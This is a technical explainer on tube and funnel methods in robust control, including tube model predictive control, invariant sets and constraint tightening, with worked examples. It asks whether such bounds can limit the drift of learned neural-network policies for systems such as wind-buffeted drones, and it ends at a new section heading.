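# Tubes and funnels in robust control, and whether they can bound the drift of learned policies

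## How small errors build up in a feedback loop

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems whose behaviour can be predicted only roughly. The designer assumes a limit on how large disturbances such as wind gusts and sensor flaws can get, rather than forecasting each one, and then proves something about every outcome possible within that limit. Some of these proofs surround a planned path with a region that the real system cannot leave. Engineers call this region a tube or a funnel, depending on the method. The idea dates from 1971 and has gained new interest because neural networks now control many systems, usually without any such proof.

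### A drone in the wind

In *Onboard Wind-Preview Model Predictive Control Using Pitot-Static Sensing for Multirotor UAVs*, Meere, Wisse and colleagues (2026) flew a 2.06 kg drone in front of an industrial fan and tried to hold it in one spot. The drone's state is its position, velocity and tilt at a given moment. The action is what the controller can set, here the total thrust and the rates at which the drone turns. A policy, also called a controller or feedback law, is the rule that maps observations to actions. The dynamics are the equations that give the next state from the current state, the action and the wind. Feedback means that the policy picks each action from a fresh measurement, 30 times a second on this drone, so each action affects the measurement used to choose the next one.

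The wind acts through drag, which grows with the square of the wind speed. With the frontal area (0.1 m²) and drag coefficient (0.5) that Meere and colleagues use, and air at sea-level density, a 4 m/s wind pushes a stationary drone with a force of about 0.49 newtons. If nothing opposes it, that push changes the drone's speed by only about 8 mm/s in one control step, but the wind keeps pushing in the steps that follow.

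In the experiment, a sheet in front of the fan opened suddenly to release a gust of roughly 4 m/s. Over ten repeats, the root-mean-square position error was 14.4 cm with the drone's standard flight software. It was 12.0 cm with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. With a wind sensor on a boom ahead of the drone, the same MPC reduced the error to 4.8 cm. These figures are averages over the gusts that occurred, whereas a tube is meant to give an upper bound on the error for any gust within a stated limit.

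### The error recursion

Take only the drone's displacement along the wind, and pretend for simplicity that this one number is the whole state. Let $z(k)$ be the displacement that the model predicts at step $k$ without any disturbance; the sequence of these values is the nominal trajectory. Let $x(k)$ be the real displacement. With a planned action $v$, an applied action $u$ and a disturbance $w$, the two evolve as

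$$z(k+1) = \alpha z(k) + \beta v(k), \qquad x(k+1) = \alpha x(k) + \beta u(k) + w(k).$$

The controller applies the planned action plus a correction proportional to the error, $u = v + K(x - z)$. This correction, the ancillary feedback, is there to stop the error from diverging, as Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2021), in *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints*, explain for the general case. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the recursion for the error $e = x - z$:

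$$e(k+1) = a\,e(k) + w(k), \qquad a = \alpha + \beta K, \qquad |w(k)| \le W.$$

Starting from zero error and applying the recursion repeatedly,

$$e(k) = w(k-1) + a\,w(k-2) + a^2 w(k-3) + \dots + a^{k-1} w(0).$$

So every past disturbance is still present in the error, multiplied by $a$ once for each step since it struck. In the worst case all the terms have full size and the same sign, which gives

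$$|e(k)| \le W\left(1 + |a| + \dots + |a|^{k-1}\right).$$

If $|a| < 1$, the sum in brackets equals $(1-|a|^k)/(1-|a|)$, and the error stays below $W/(1-|a|)$ forever. If $|a| = 1$, the bound is $kW$ and grows linearly. If $|a| > 1$, it is $W(|a|^k - 1)/(|a| - 1)$, which grows geometrically. (An initial error adds a further $|a|^k|e(0)|$ in each case.) With a disturbance of at most 1 cm per step:

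| $a$ | Worst error after 30 steps | Worst error after 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 2 cm |
| 0.95 | 15.7 cm | 19.9 cm | 20 cm |
| 1 | 30 cm | 1 m | none |
| 1.05 | 66 cm | 26 m | none |

At 30 steps a second, 100 steps take a little over three seconds. Real gusts partly cancel out, so the typical error is smaller than the worst case, but the bound holds without any assumption about probabilities.

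A real drone's state includes at least a position and a velocity, so $a$ becomes a matrix $A$. The condition $|a|<1$ becomes the condition that all eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its characteristic directions, have size below 1. Errors still fade when this condition holds, and some grow if any eigenvalue has size above 1.

### From a wrong observation to a disturbance

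Sensor error contributes to $w$ as well as wind. The wind sensor of Meere and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 0.72 m/s in a hover test. Suppose a controller computes the drag from the sensor's reading and leans the drone into the wind to cancel it. If the true wind is 4 m/s and the reading is 4.72 m/s, the drone pushes about 0.19 newtons too hard. This has the same effect on the next state as an extra gust of that force, changing the drone's speed by about 3 mm/s per step.

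To put this generally, compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi^*$ that would do the right thing, and let the observation be the true state plus an error $\delta$. The action error is the difference between the action taken and the reference action in the same true state, and it splits into two parts:

$$\Delta u = \underbrace{\pi(x+\delta) - \pi(x)}_{\text{reaction to the wrong observation}} + \underbrace{\pi(x) - \pi^*(x)}_{\text{error even with perfect sensors}}.$$

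The reaction to the wrong observation is at most $L|\delta|$ if the policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. The remaining part is what Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, define as the policy error. In the dynamics the whole action error appears as an extra term $\beta\,\Delta u$ next to the wind. With wind effects of at most $W_0$, observation errors of at most $D$ and a policy error of at most $\varepsilon$, the recursion therefore holds with

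$$W = W_0 + |\beta|\,(LD + \varepsilon),$$

where $a$ now describes the loop under the reference policy.

For neural networks, $L$ can be large, so small perturbations can produce disproportionate changes in the action. Cheng and colleagues trace the jittery behaviour of many learned policies to this sensitivity. They trained a policy to copy 20 successful runs through a maze. Its actions jumped from one step to the next and it took a poor route, while a policy also trained to match the actions' rate of change moved smoothly. However, this result doesn't establish the bound on $L$ that the formula needs.

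### Why a proof about one step is not a proof about the trajectory

A limit on the action error limits $W$ but not $a$. In the table, the same error of 1 cm per step leads to 2 cm or 26 m of drift, depending on $a$, which cannot be determined by inspecting a single step. This limitation applies to certificates that bound how much a network's action can change at a given observation. Such a certificate also holds only at the observation for which it was computed, and drift carries the system to others.

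One can still get a trajectory bound by assuming a limit $L_x$ on how much one step of the dynamics can magnify a difference in state. With this assumption, a lemma in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) bounds the gap between two runs of $T$ steps by the largest difference in their actions, times a constant, times $1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{T-1}$. This is the scalar recursion with $L_x$ in place of $|a|$. The bound leaves out any correcting effect of feedback, so for a system that magnifies differences it is useful only over short runs.

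*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyzes how errors build up through feedback when a policy learns by copying an expert. If errors in the system decay at a geometric rate $\rho < 1$ under the learned policy, the extra cost of a whole run is at most $C/(1-\rho)$ times the sum of the one-step action errors along the expert's runs, for some constant $C$. This bound is the counterpart of $W/(1-|a|)$.

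Their main result concerns learners that cannot guarantee this condition. They construct a family of problems in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert. The learner sees only demonstrations and must return a smooth policy with at most simple noise. For any such learner, some problem in the family makes its error over $H$ steps grow like $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling. The construction uses pairs of systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it has. Knowing the dynamics would remove the difficulty, since the learner could then restrict itself to policies that stabilise the true system.

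This is a worst case, and it does not cover learners that practise on the system itself. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain copying works if the demonstrations cover the states around the expert's path widely enough. Even when the one-step error is small, whether errors compound depends on the policy and the dynamics together.

### Sets, tubes and funnels

With several state variables, sets replace intervals. The disturbance bound becomes the set $\mathbb{W}$ of all allowed disturbances, which in one dimension is the interval from $-W$ to $W$.

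Tube methods add and subtract such sets with two operations. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) defines both. The Minkowski sum $X \oplus Y$ contains every $x + y$ with $x$ in $X$ and $y$ in $Y$. For example, sliding the centre of a ±1 cm segment along a ±19 cm segment covers ±20 cm. The Pontryagin difference $X \ominus Y$ contains every point $z$ for which a copy of $Y$ centred on $z$ fits inside $X$. If a drone has 100 cm of free space on either side and its error can reach 20 cm, the difference is ±80 cm, and a plan that stays within ±80 cm keeps the real drone within the free space. If $Y$ is too big to fit anywhere in $X$, the difference is empty.

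A robust positively invariant set is a set that the state or error never leaves once inside, under any allowed disturbance. For the system $x^+ = Ax + w$, where $x^+$ is the next state, this means that $Ax + w$ lies in the set for every $x$ in the set and every allowed disturbance $w$ in $\mathbb{W}$ (Trodden, 2015, *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*). In one dimension, the segment from $-r$ to $r$ is invariant if $|a|r + W \le r$, or equivalently $r \ge W/(1-|a|)$. With $a = 0.95$ and $W$ = 1 cm, one step shrinks ±20 cm to ±19 cm, and the disturbance widens it to ±20 cm again. The half-width of the smallest invariant segment is therefore the limit from the error recursion. In more dimensions, the smallest invariant set is still the set of states that the disturbance can reach from the origin, but Trodden notes that it is generally impossible to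 compute exactly, so engineers use slightly larger approximations.

Sometimes no such set fits within the limits of the task. Suppose the drone must stay within ±15 cm. Wang and Axehill find the largest invariant set by working backwards, keeping at each round only the states from which every possible next state lies in the current set. In the first round, subtracting the disturbance (the Pontryagin difference) shrinks ±15 cm to ±14 cm, and dividing by 0.95 widens that to about ±14.7 cm. The segment keeps shrinking, and after 28 rounds nothing is left, so the worst allowed wind can push the drone past 15 cm within 28 steps even if it starts exactly in the middle. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies the same collapse when the controller may choose its actions freely, and derives conditions under which a large enough disturbance leaves no invariant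 set, even with a perfect model.

If the nominal trajectory is drawn as a line with time running to the right, the tube is the band around it that covers every value the real state could take at each moment. In the example, when the system starts exactly on the nominal trajectory, the tube's half-width is 1 cm after one step and 1.95 cm after two, and it keeps growing towards 20 cm. A simpler tube uses a half-width of 20 cm throughout.

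A funnel is a band around a finite trajectory. Its width varies over time, and every run that starts in its inlet stays inside until the outlet. With an inlet of ±50 cm and the same $a$ and $W$, the funnel narrows to about ±26 cm after 30 steps.

### Policies learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, by letting it control a real or simulated system. Each action earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards. Model-free algorithms use only the states, actions and rewards that occurred. A simulator contains equations of motion, but these algorithms only draw samples from it. This training produces a policy with a high average reward, but no value for $a$ or $W$.

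Reinforcement learning without a model of the system also doesn't provide a proof of stability. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* that the usual proof needs a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state whose decrease shows that the system moves towards its target. An engineer with a model can check the decrease by calculation, but without one they would have to test every possible pair of consecutive states. *React to Surprises* (2025) proposes building stability into the class of policies before training starts, so that stability doesn't depend on the reward or the data.

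Learned policies can still fly very well. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), a policy given a wind estimate had a smaller horizontal error than a conventional controller in all 144 matched climbing flights, in simulated turbulence with mean winds of 3 to 9 m/s. These results do not, however, bound the policy's error in other flights. *GustPilot* (2026) tested a learned policy on a real 50 g drone in fan wind of up to 7 m/s. The network only chose the desired velocity and a conventional onboard controller tracked it, so engineers can analyse at least the tracking loop with familiar methods.

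Does the tube carry over to policies like these? And what does it need that they lack?

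## Tubes for linear systems, 1971 to 2006

### Target tubes

In 1971 a tube was a specification that the designer wrote before looking for a controller. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) took a system with known equations and assigned it a permitted region $X_k$ for each time step $k$. Together these regions form the target tube. They asked which starting states allow some feedback law to keep the state in the tube for all $N$ steps, despite any disturbance within a known bound. They suggested uses such as spacecraft re-entry and chemical processes, where the state must stay out of a critical region with certainty.

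Their solution works backwards from the last step. For dynamics of the form $x^+ = f(x,u) + w$, with $u$ in a set $\mathbb{U}$ of possible actions and $w$ in the disturbance set $\mathbb{W}$, each round computes

$$E_{k+1} = X^*_{k+1} \ominus \mathbb{W}, \qquad T_k = \{x : f(x,u) \in E_{k+1} \text{ for some } u \in \mathbb{U}\}, \qquad X^*_k = T_k \cap X_k,$$

starting from $X^*_N = X_N$. The controller has to aim at a point in $E_{k+1}$, because from there no allowed disturbance can push the next state out of $X^*_{k+1}$. The set $T_k$ contains the states from which some possible action hits $E_{k+1}$. The intersection then discards any state that is already outside the permitted region at step $k$.

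A system with one state variable is enough to try this out:

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1, \quad |x| \le 1, \quad |u| \le 0.5.$$

Without control, a deviation grows by 20% per step, much as a balanced pole falls faster the further it leans. The calculation works backwards from the limits of ±1. To end a step within them, the controller must aim within ±0.9, which it can do from any state with $1.2|x| \le 0.9 + 0.5$, or within ±1.17. Intersecting this range with the limits gives ±1 again, so the controller can keep any state that starts within the limits there for any number of steps. With an actuator half as strong ($|u| \le 0.25$), the sets would shrink towards ±0.75 with each round of the calculation.

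Bertsekas and Rhodes describe the problem as a game between the controller and an adversary called Nature, which sees each action before it picks the disturbance. The computed sets are exact, meaning that the controller can always keep the state in the tube if the state starts inside $T_0$, and Nature can always force it out at some step if it starts outside.

Exact sets take a lot of computation and memory when there are many state variables, because the designer must compute all the sets in advance and store them. Bertsekas and Rhodes consider this extremely difficult if not infeasible unless the limits are polyhedra (regions with flat faces). They therefore also gave an algorithm that fits ellipsoids inside the true sets. Its advantage is that it produces linear control laws, but it can reject starting states outside the ellipsoid that a better controller could handle.

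### Why a fixed plan fails

MPC solves a planning problem only for the system's current state, instead of computing an answer for every possible state. The simplest way to make the plan robust is to find one sequence of actions that keeps the system within its limits under every allowed disturbance.

For the example system, no such plan exists beyond six steps. With the actions fixed in advance, nothing corrects the error, and the error recursion applies with $a = 1.2$ and $W = 0.1$. Its bound is 0.99 after six steps, 1.29 after seven and about 2.6 after ten. From the seventh step on, the error alone can exceed the limit of 1, so no ten-step plan is safe, even for a system that starts at zero. Yet the backward calculation showed that a feedback law keeps every start safe forever. A real MPC controller would replan after each step and correct the error, but the planning problem leaves out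 those future corrections and so has no solution.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, call the fixed-sequence formulation too conservative for this reason. The alternative is to plan over policies, choosing one action for now and a function from states to actions for each later step. They point out that this optimisation has infinitely many dimensions and that nobody can solve it directly.

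The problem has a finite version when the model is linear, the cost is convex and the disturbance set is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron), because it is then enough to consider disturbances at the corners of the set. The optimiser assigns a separate action sequence to each sequence of corners, and a causality constraint forces two action sequences to agree as long as their disturbances have been the same. Kerrigan and Maciejowski showed how to write the problem as a single linear programme with a stability guarantee. However, the number of corner sequences typically grows exponentially with the horizon. The example has two corners, which give 1,024 sequences over ten steps. A square disturbance set for a system with two state variables has four corners, which give about $10^{12}$ sequences over twenty steps.

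### Fix the feedback, optimise the plan

Tubes became practical through a compromise in which designers choose the feedback rule once, offline, and optimise only a nominal plan online. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, noted that limits and disturbances together can drive a predictive controller into a state where its planning problem has no solution, and showed that suitably stricter limits in the planning problem make the controller robust. David Mayne and Wilbur Langson published a closely related scheme the same year. Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues (2004), in *Robust model predictive control using tubes*, designed controllers that steer the state along a tube to a terminal set in a given number of steps, for every allowed disturbance sequence. In 2005 Mayne, María Seron and Saša Raković gave the scheme the form that later work usually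 builds on.

Let the system be $x^+ = Ax + Bu + w$ with $x$ in a set $\mathbb{X}$ and $u$ in $\mathbb{U}$, and let $z^+ = Az + Bv$ be its nominal model. As in the scalar recursion, the controller applies

$$u = v + K(x - z).$$

and the error in $x = z + e$ follows

$$e^+ = (A + BK)\,e + w.$$

The plan $v$ has dropped out, so the error behaves in the same way whatever the plan is, and the designer can bound it before anyone has chosen a plan. If $K$ makes all eigenvalues of $A+BK$ smaller than 1 in size, the error has a bounded robust positively invariant set $Z$:

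$$(A+BK)Z \oplus \mathbb{W} \subseteq Z.$$

If the real state starts in $z(0) \oplus Z$, it stays in $z(k) \oplus Z$ at every later step. These sets form a tube with the constant cross-section $Z$. (Tubes whose size varies came later.)

The plan must keep its distance from the state limits, like the drone that had to plan within ±80 cm. It also has to leave room in the actuator's range for the correction $Ke$, which can take any value in $KZ$:

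$$z \in \mathbb{X} \ominus Z, \qquad v \in \mathbb{U} \ominus KZ.$$

This is constraint tightening. Every set in it comes from $A$, $B$, $K$, the limits and the disturbance bound, so the derivation requires a model.

A plan of finite length also needs a safe ending, or the controller might steer the system into a corner just beyond its horizon. The nominal trajectory must therefore end in a terminal set $\mathbb{X}_T$ where the simple rule $v = Kz$ can take over for good. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control*, state the conditions compactly:

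$$(A+BK)\mathbb{X}_T \subseteq \mathbb{X}_T, \qquad \mathbb{X}_T \subseteq \mathbb{X} \ominus Z, \qquad K\mathbb{X}_T \subseteq \mathbb{U} \ominus KZ.$$

At each time step the controller measures $x$ and solves

$$\min_{z_0,\dots,z_N,\;v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(z_i, v_i) + m(z_N)$$

subject to

$$z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i, \quad z_i \in \mathbb{X} \ominus Z, \quad v_i \in \mathbb{U} \ominus KZ, \quad z_N \in \mathbb{X}_T, \quad x \in z_0 \oplus Z.$$

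Here $\ell$ is a quadratic cost per step, with positive weight on both state and action, and $m$ is a quadratic terminal cost that satisfies $m((A+BK)z) + \ell(z,Kz) \le m(z)$ in the terminal set. If the limits are polyhedral, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly and to the global optimum. The controller applies $u = v_0 + K(x - z_0)$ and repeats the procedure at the next step.

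The initial nominal state $z_0$ is a variable in this problem. Schwenkel and colleagues compare the three ways researchers had chosen it. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa restarted the plan at the measured state, $z_0 = x$, which uses the new measurement but isn't always the better starting point. Mayne and Langson let the nominal state continue from its old value and ignored the measurement, which is easier to analyse. The 2005 version lets the optimiser choose any $z_0$ whose tube contains $x$. According to Schwenkel and colleagues, this speeds up convergence and enlarges the set of states from which the controller works. In their numerical example, which has a more complicated kind of uncertainty, the free version had a solution from a starting state where the fixed version had none. The fixed version still had none from a point 0.6 times as far from the target.

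### The proof

Suppose the programme has a solution at the current state $x$, with nominal states $z_0, \dots, z_N$ and actions $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$. After the controller has acted and the disturbance has struck, the new state satisfies

$$x^+ - z_1 = (A+BK)(x - z_0) + w \in Z,$$

because $x - z_0$ was in $Z$ and $Z$ is invariant. The old plan's second state, $z_1$, is therefore an admissible starting point for the new plan. Now shift the old plan by one step and extend it with the terminal rule:

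$$z_1, \dots, z_N, (A+BK)z_N \qquad \text{with actions} \qquad v_1, \dots, v_{N-1}, Kz_N.$$

The old steps already satisfy the tightened limits. The added step satisfies them because $z_N$ is in $\mathbb{X}_T$, and the new end point is in $\mathbb{X}_T$ because the rule $v = Kz$ keeps the state in that set. So the new problem has at least one admissible plan, whichever disturbance occurred. By induction, a solution at the first step implies a solution at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. The real state and input also stay within their limits, since $x \in z_0 \oplus Z \subseteq \mathbb{X}$ and $u \in v_0 \oplus KZ \subseteq \mathbb{U}$.

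The same shifted plan proves convergence. Write $V(x)$ for the optimal cost at $x$. The shifted plan saves the cost of the old first step and adds the cost of the new last one, so

$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - \ell(z_0,v_0) - m(z_N) + \ell(z_N,Kz_N) + m((A+BK)z_N) \le V(x) - \ell(z_0, v_0).$$

The disturbance doesn't appear in this inequality. Since $V$ is never negative, the costs $\ell(z_0,v_0)$ over the whole run add up to at most the initial $V$, so the optimal $z_0$ tends to zero.

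The centre of the tube converges to the target. The real state generally doesn't, because the disturbance keeps pushing it, but its distance to the set $Z$ around the target goes to zero. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, state this as robust exponential stability of $Z$, meaning that after $i$ steps the state's distance to $Z$ is at most $c\gamma^i$ times the initial distance, for some constants $c > 0$ and $\gamma < 1$. Once the state is inside $Z$, the optimal plan starts at the target and applies no nominal input ($z_0 = 0$, $v_0 = 0$), so the controller reduces to $u = Kx$. They call $Z$ the "origin" of the uncertain system.

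### The example in numbers

For the system $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$, setting $K = -0.7$ gives $A + BK = 0.5$, so the smallest invariant set has half-width $0.1/(1-0.5) = 0.2$. The corrections can reach $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$. This leaves $|z| \le 0.8$ for the nominal state and $|v| \le 0.36$ for the nominal action. The terminal set can have a half-width of at most about 0.51, because $0.7|z|$ must not exceed 0.36 within it.

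The horizon limits how far from the target the system may start. With a horizon of one step, the nominal state can reach the terminal set from anywhere within ±0.73, so the real state may start within ±0.93. A horizon of two steps covers all nominal states within ±0.8, and hence all real states within ±1. In this small example the tube controller handles every start that the exact method of 1971 does. A smaller terminal set would reduce this range. If the plan had to end exactly at zero, two steps would suffice only from within ±0.75. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, studied this trade-off between a large region of possible starts and a guarantee of ending in the smallest invariant region. Kerrigan and Maciejowski note that their controller can combine a large terminal set with convergence to the smallest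 invariant set if the system switches to $u = Kx$ after entering the largest one.

Now let the system start at the very edge, $x = 1$, and let the worst gust, $w = +0.1$, blow at every step. With a two-step horizon, $\ell = z^2 + 0.1v^2$ and $m = 1.4z^2$, the quadratic programme gives:

| Step | Real state $x$ | Chosen centre $z_0$ | Planned action $v_0$ | Applied action $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
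| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.15 |

The plan and the correction together use the actuator's full range for three steps without exceeding it. The state then approaches 0.2 and stays there for as long as the gust lasts.

If the first gust had blown the other way, the state after one step would have been 0.6. The old plan's centre would also have been at 0.6, but a tube centred on 0.4 contains the state too. Leaving $z_0$ free is useful in practice because the optimiser would choose the tube centred on 0.4 and have less distance left to cover.

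The choice of $K$ decides how much is left for the plan:

| $K$ | $A+BK$ | Tube half-width | Left for nominal state | Left for nominal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.95 | 2.0 | none | none |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

Weak feedback stabilises the error but makes the tube wider than the free space. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2010), in *Robust tube-based MPC for tracking of constrained linear systems with additive disturbances*, warn that the tightened limits must not be empty and that it isn't easy to find a $K$ that ensures this. The value $-1.2$, which cancels each error in the next step, looks best here for both tube width and actuator use, partly because the example has one state variable and a perfect sensor. With several state variables, a narrower tube often takes a larger share of the actuator's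 range.

The table's calculation can be extended to a controller that only approximates the exact rule. If $K = -0.7$ and the applied action differs from $v + K(x-z)$ by up to $\varepsilon$, as it might if a neural network imitated the rule, the disturbance bound rises to $0.1 + \varepsilon$ and the tube's half-width to $0.2 + 2\varepsilon$. Corrections then need $0.14 + 1.4\varepsilon$ of the actuator's range, and the action error itself needs another $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$ nothing is left for the plan. The tube can therefore absorb a bounded action error, but each unit of error reduces the nominal action range by 2.4 units.

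### Approximating the smallest invariant set

The smaller $Z$ is, the less the designer has to take away from the plan. Kerrigan and Maciejowski give the formula for the smallest possible set, with $A_K = A + BK$:

$$F_\infty = \mathbb{W} \oplus A_K\mathbb{W} \oplus A_K^2\mathbb{W} \oplus \cdots$$

This is the sum of past disturbances from the error recursion, with sets in place of numbers. With more than one state variable, each term may add new faces to the set, and a computer can't sum infinitely many terms.

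Simply stopping after $s$ terms doesn't work. The partial sum $F_s$ is generally too small to be invariant, because it leaves out the older disturbances. Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, solved this by scaling the partial sum up slightly. Choose $s$ large enough that the next term fits into a shrunken copy of the disturbance set, $A_K^s\mathbb{W} \subseteq \alpha\mathbb{W}$ with $\alpha < 1$, and take

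$$Z = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,F_s.$$

To check that this set is invariant, apply one step of the error dynamics. The terms of $F_s$ each move up by one power of $A_K$, and the last becomes $A_K^s\mathbb{W}$, which fits into $\alpha\mathbb{W}$. The fresh disturbance $\mathbb{W}$ equals $\frac{1}{1-\alpha}(1-\alpha)\mathbb{W}$. Therefore

$$A_K Z \oplus \mathbb{W} \subseteq \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(A_K\mathbb{W} \oplus \dots \oplus A_K^{s-1}\mathbb{W} \oplus \alpha\mathbb{W} \oplus (1-\alpha)\mathbb{W}\right) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}F_s = Z,$$

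because $\alpha\mathbb{W} \oplus (1-\alpha)\mathbb{W} = \mathbb{W}$ for a convex set. As $s$ grows, $\alpha$ tends to zero and $Z$ approaches $F_\infty$ as closely as the designer likes.

Wang and colleagues use a standard test system that shows how fast this goes. It has a position and a velocity,

$$x^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} u + w, \qquad K = -(0.62,\ 1.27),$$

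with disturbances of up to 0.1 in each component, a velocity limit of 2 in one direction and actions of at most 1 in size. The smallest invariant set extends about 0.264 in position and 0.250 in velocity. The scaled set from three terms is 8% too wide in position, and the one from five terms 0.6% too wide. About eight terms are enough for the accuracy of $10^{-4}$ that Wang and colleagues chose. The plan must then keep the velocity below 1.75 and the action below about 0.72, so a disturbance with a tenth of the actuator's strength takes up more than a quarter of its range.

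For larger systems, the set can have too many faces to handle easily. Trodden limits their number by fixing their directions in advance. A single linear programme then finds the smallest invariant set with faces in those directions. Kouramas, Raković and colleagues, in *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, extended the approximation to systems whose matrix $A_K$ is itself uncertain or switches between several values.

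Raković and Mayne optimised the feedback together with the set. Their rule removes the effect of each disturbance completely after a fixed number of steps, so the infinite sum becomes a finite one. The designer weighs the tube's share of the state limits against its share of the actuator's range. In their example, also with two state variables, the disturbance can reach 0.5 in each component, the state limits are 1.85 and 2, and the action limit is 2.4. The optimised tube has half-widths of 0.925 and 1, exactly half of the state limits, and reserves 0.88 of the action. The feedback is piecewise affine, which means it follows a different linear formula in each of several regions. They argue that it gives a narrower tube than a fixed matrix $K$.

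### Running it on a real system

The designer computes all the sets offline. The quadratic programme solved online is only slightly larger than that of ordinary MPC, because it adds only the choice of $z_0$. For small systems, the designer can also solve it in advance for every possible state and store the answer as a table of regions, each with its own linear formula. But the table grows quickly with the horizon. For their test system, Wang and colleagues counted 1,648 regions with a horizon of ten steps and 42,700 with seventy, which takes 27 megabytes. Their own algorithm splits the problem into small pieces and needs 36 kilobytes for any horizon.

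A change of target can break the guarantee, because the proof of recursive feasibility relies on a fixed terminal set. Limon and colleagues show this with a system of two state variables. A controller with a two-step horizon works for one target, but when the target moves, the system would need at least six steps to reach the new terminal set, so the planning problem has no solution. They let the optimiser choose an intermediate resting point along with the plan, and they penalise that point's distance from the real target. The planning problem then remains solvable for any target, and if the target is out of reach, the system goes to the closest reachable point.

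They tested this controller on a nonlinear laboratory plant of four interconnected tanks. To apply the linear theory, they treated the linear model's errors as part of the disturbance, so $\mathbb{W}$ had to contain $x^+ - Ax - Bu$ for every state and action within the limits. The plant remained stable and reached its targets without a lasting offset. This result supports the method, but the guarantee holds only if $\mathbb{W}$ does contain all these errors, which a finite number of measurements can disprove but not fully confirm.

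### Imperfect observations

The methods so far assume that the state is known exactly. Bertsekas and Rhodes had already considered noisy measurements in 1971. They used an estimator that returns an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the true state, shrank the target tube by the size of that ellipsoid, and controlled the ellipsoid's centre as if it were the state. The estimation error acts as another bounded disturbance on the centre's dynamics. *Robust output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems* (Mayne, Raković and colleagues, 2006) combined this kind of separation between estimation and control with tube MPC.

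Let the sensors deliver $y = Cx + \eta$ with a bounded error $\eta$. A Luenberger observer, which is a copy of the model with a correction towards the measurements, computes an estimate $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x}^+ = A\hat{x} + Bu + L(y - C\hat{x}).$$

The real state now differs from the nominal one for two reasons. The estimate may be wrong, by $\tilde{x} = x - \hat{x}$, and the estimate may be away from the plan, by $\bar{e} = \hat{x} - z$. With the control law $u = v + K(\hat{x} - z)$, these errors follow

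$$\tilde{x}^+ = (A - LC)\,\tilde{x} + w - L\eta, \qquad \bar{e}^+ = (A+BK)\,\bar{e} + L(C\tilde{x} + \eta).$$

The equation for the estimation error contains neither the plan nor the control error, so the designer can compute an invariant set $\tilde{S}$ for it first. That set bounds the disturbance in the equation for the control error, which then has an invariant set $\bar{S}$ of its own. If both errors start in their sets, the real state always lies in $z \oplus \tilde{S} \oplus \bar{S}$. The plan must respect

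$$z \in \mathbb{X} \ominus (\tilde{S} \oplus \bar{S}), \qquad v \in \mathbb{U} \ominus K\bar{S},$$

and the optimiser chooses $z_0$ such that $\hat{x} \in z_0 \oplus \bar{S}$. The remaining steps of the proof carry over, with $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$.

Suppose the sensor in the scalar example has an error of at most 0.05, and $L = 1$. Each step multiplies the estimation error by 0.2 and adds at most 0.15, so $\tilde{S}$ has half-width $0.15/0.8 \approx 0.19$. Each step also adds at most $0.19 + 0.05 \approx 0.24$ to the control error, so $\bar{S}$ has half-width of about 0.48. Together they take up 0.66 of the state limit of 1, compared with 0.2 with a perfect sensor. The nominal limits fall from 0.8 to 0.34 for the state and from 0.36 to 0.17 for the action.

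Much of this loss comes from using two separate sets, which allow the worst estimation error and the worst control error to occur together even though the same disturbances cause both. Adding up each disturbance's combined effect on the two errors lowers the bound from 0.66 to 0.46. Bertsekas and Rhodes had pointed out this weakness in their own scheme, so they presented their condition as sufficient but not necessary. The sensor in this example also measures the entire state, so the controller could feed the noisy reading straight back without an observer, which gives an error bound of 0.27. An observer is worthwhile when the sensors measure only part of the state, such as position but not velocity.

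## Funnels and LQR-trees, from 1985

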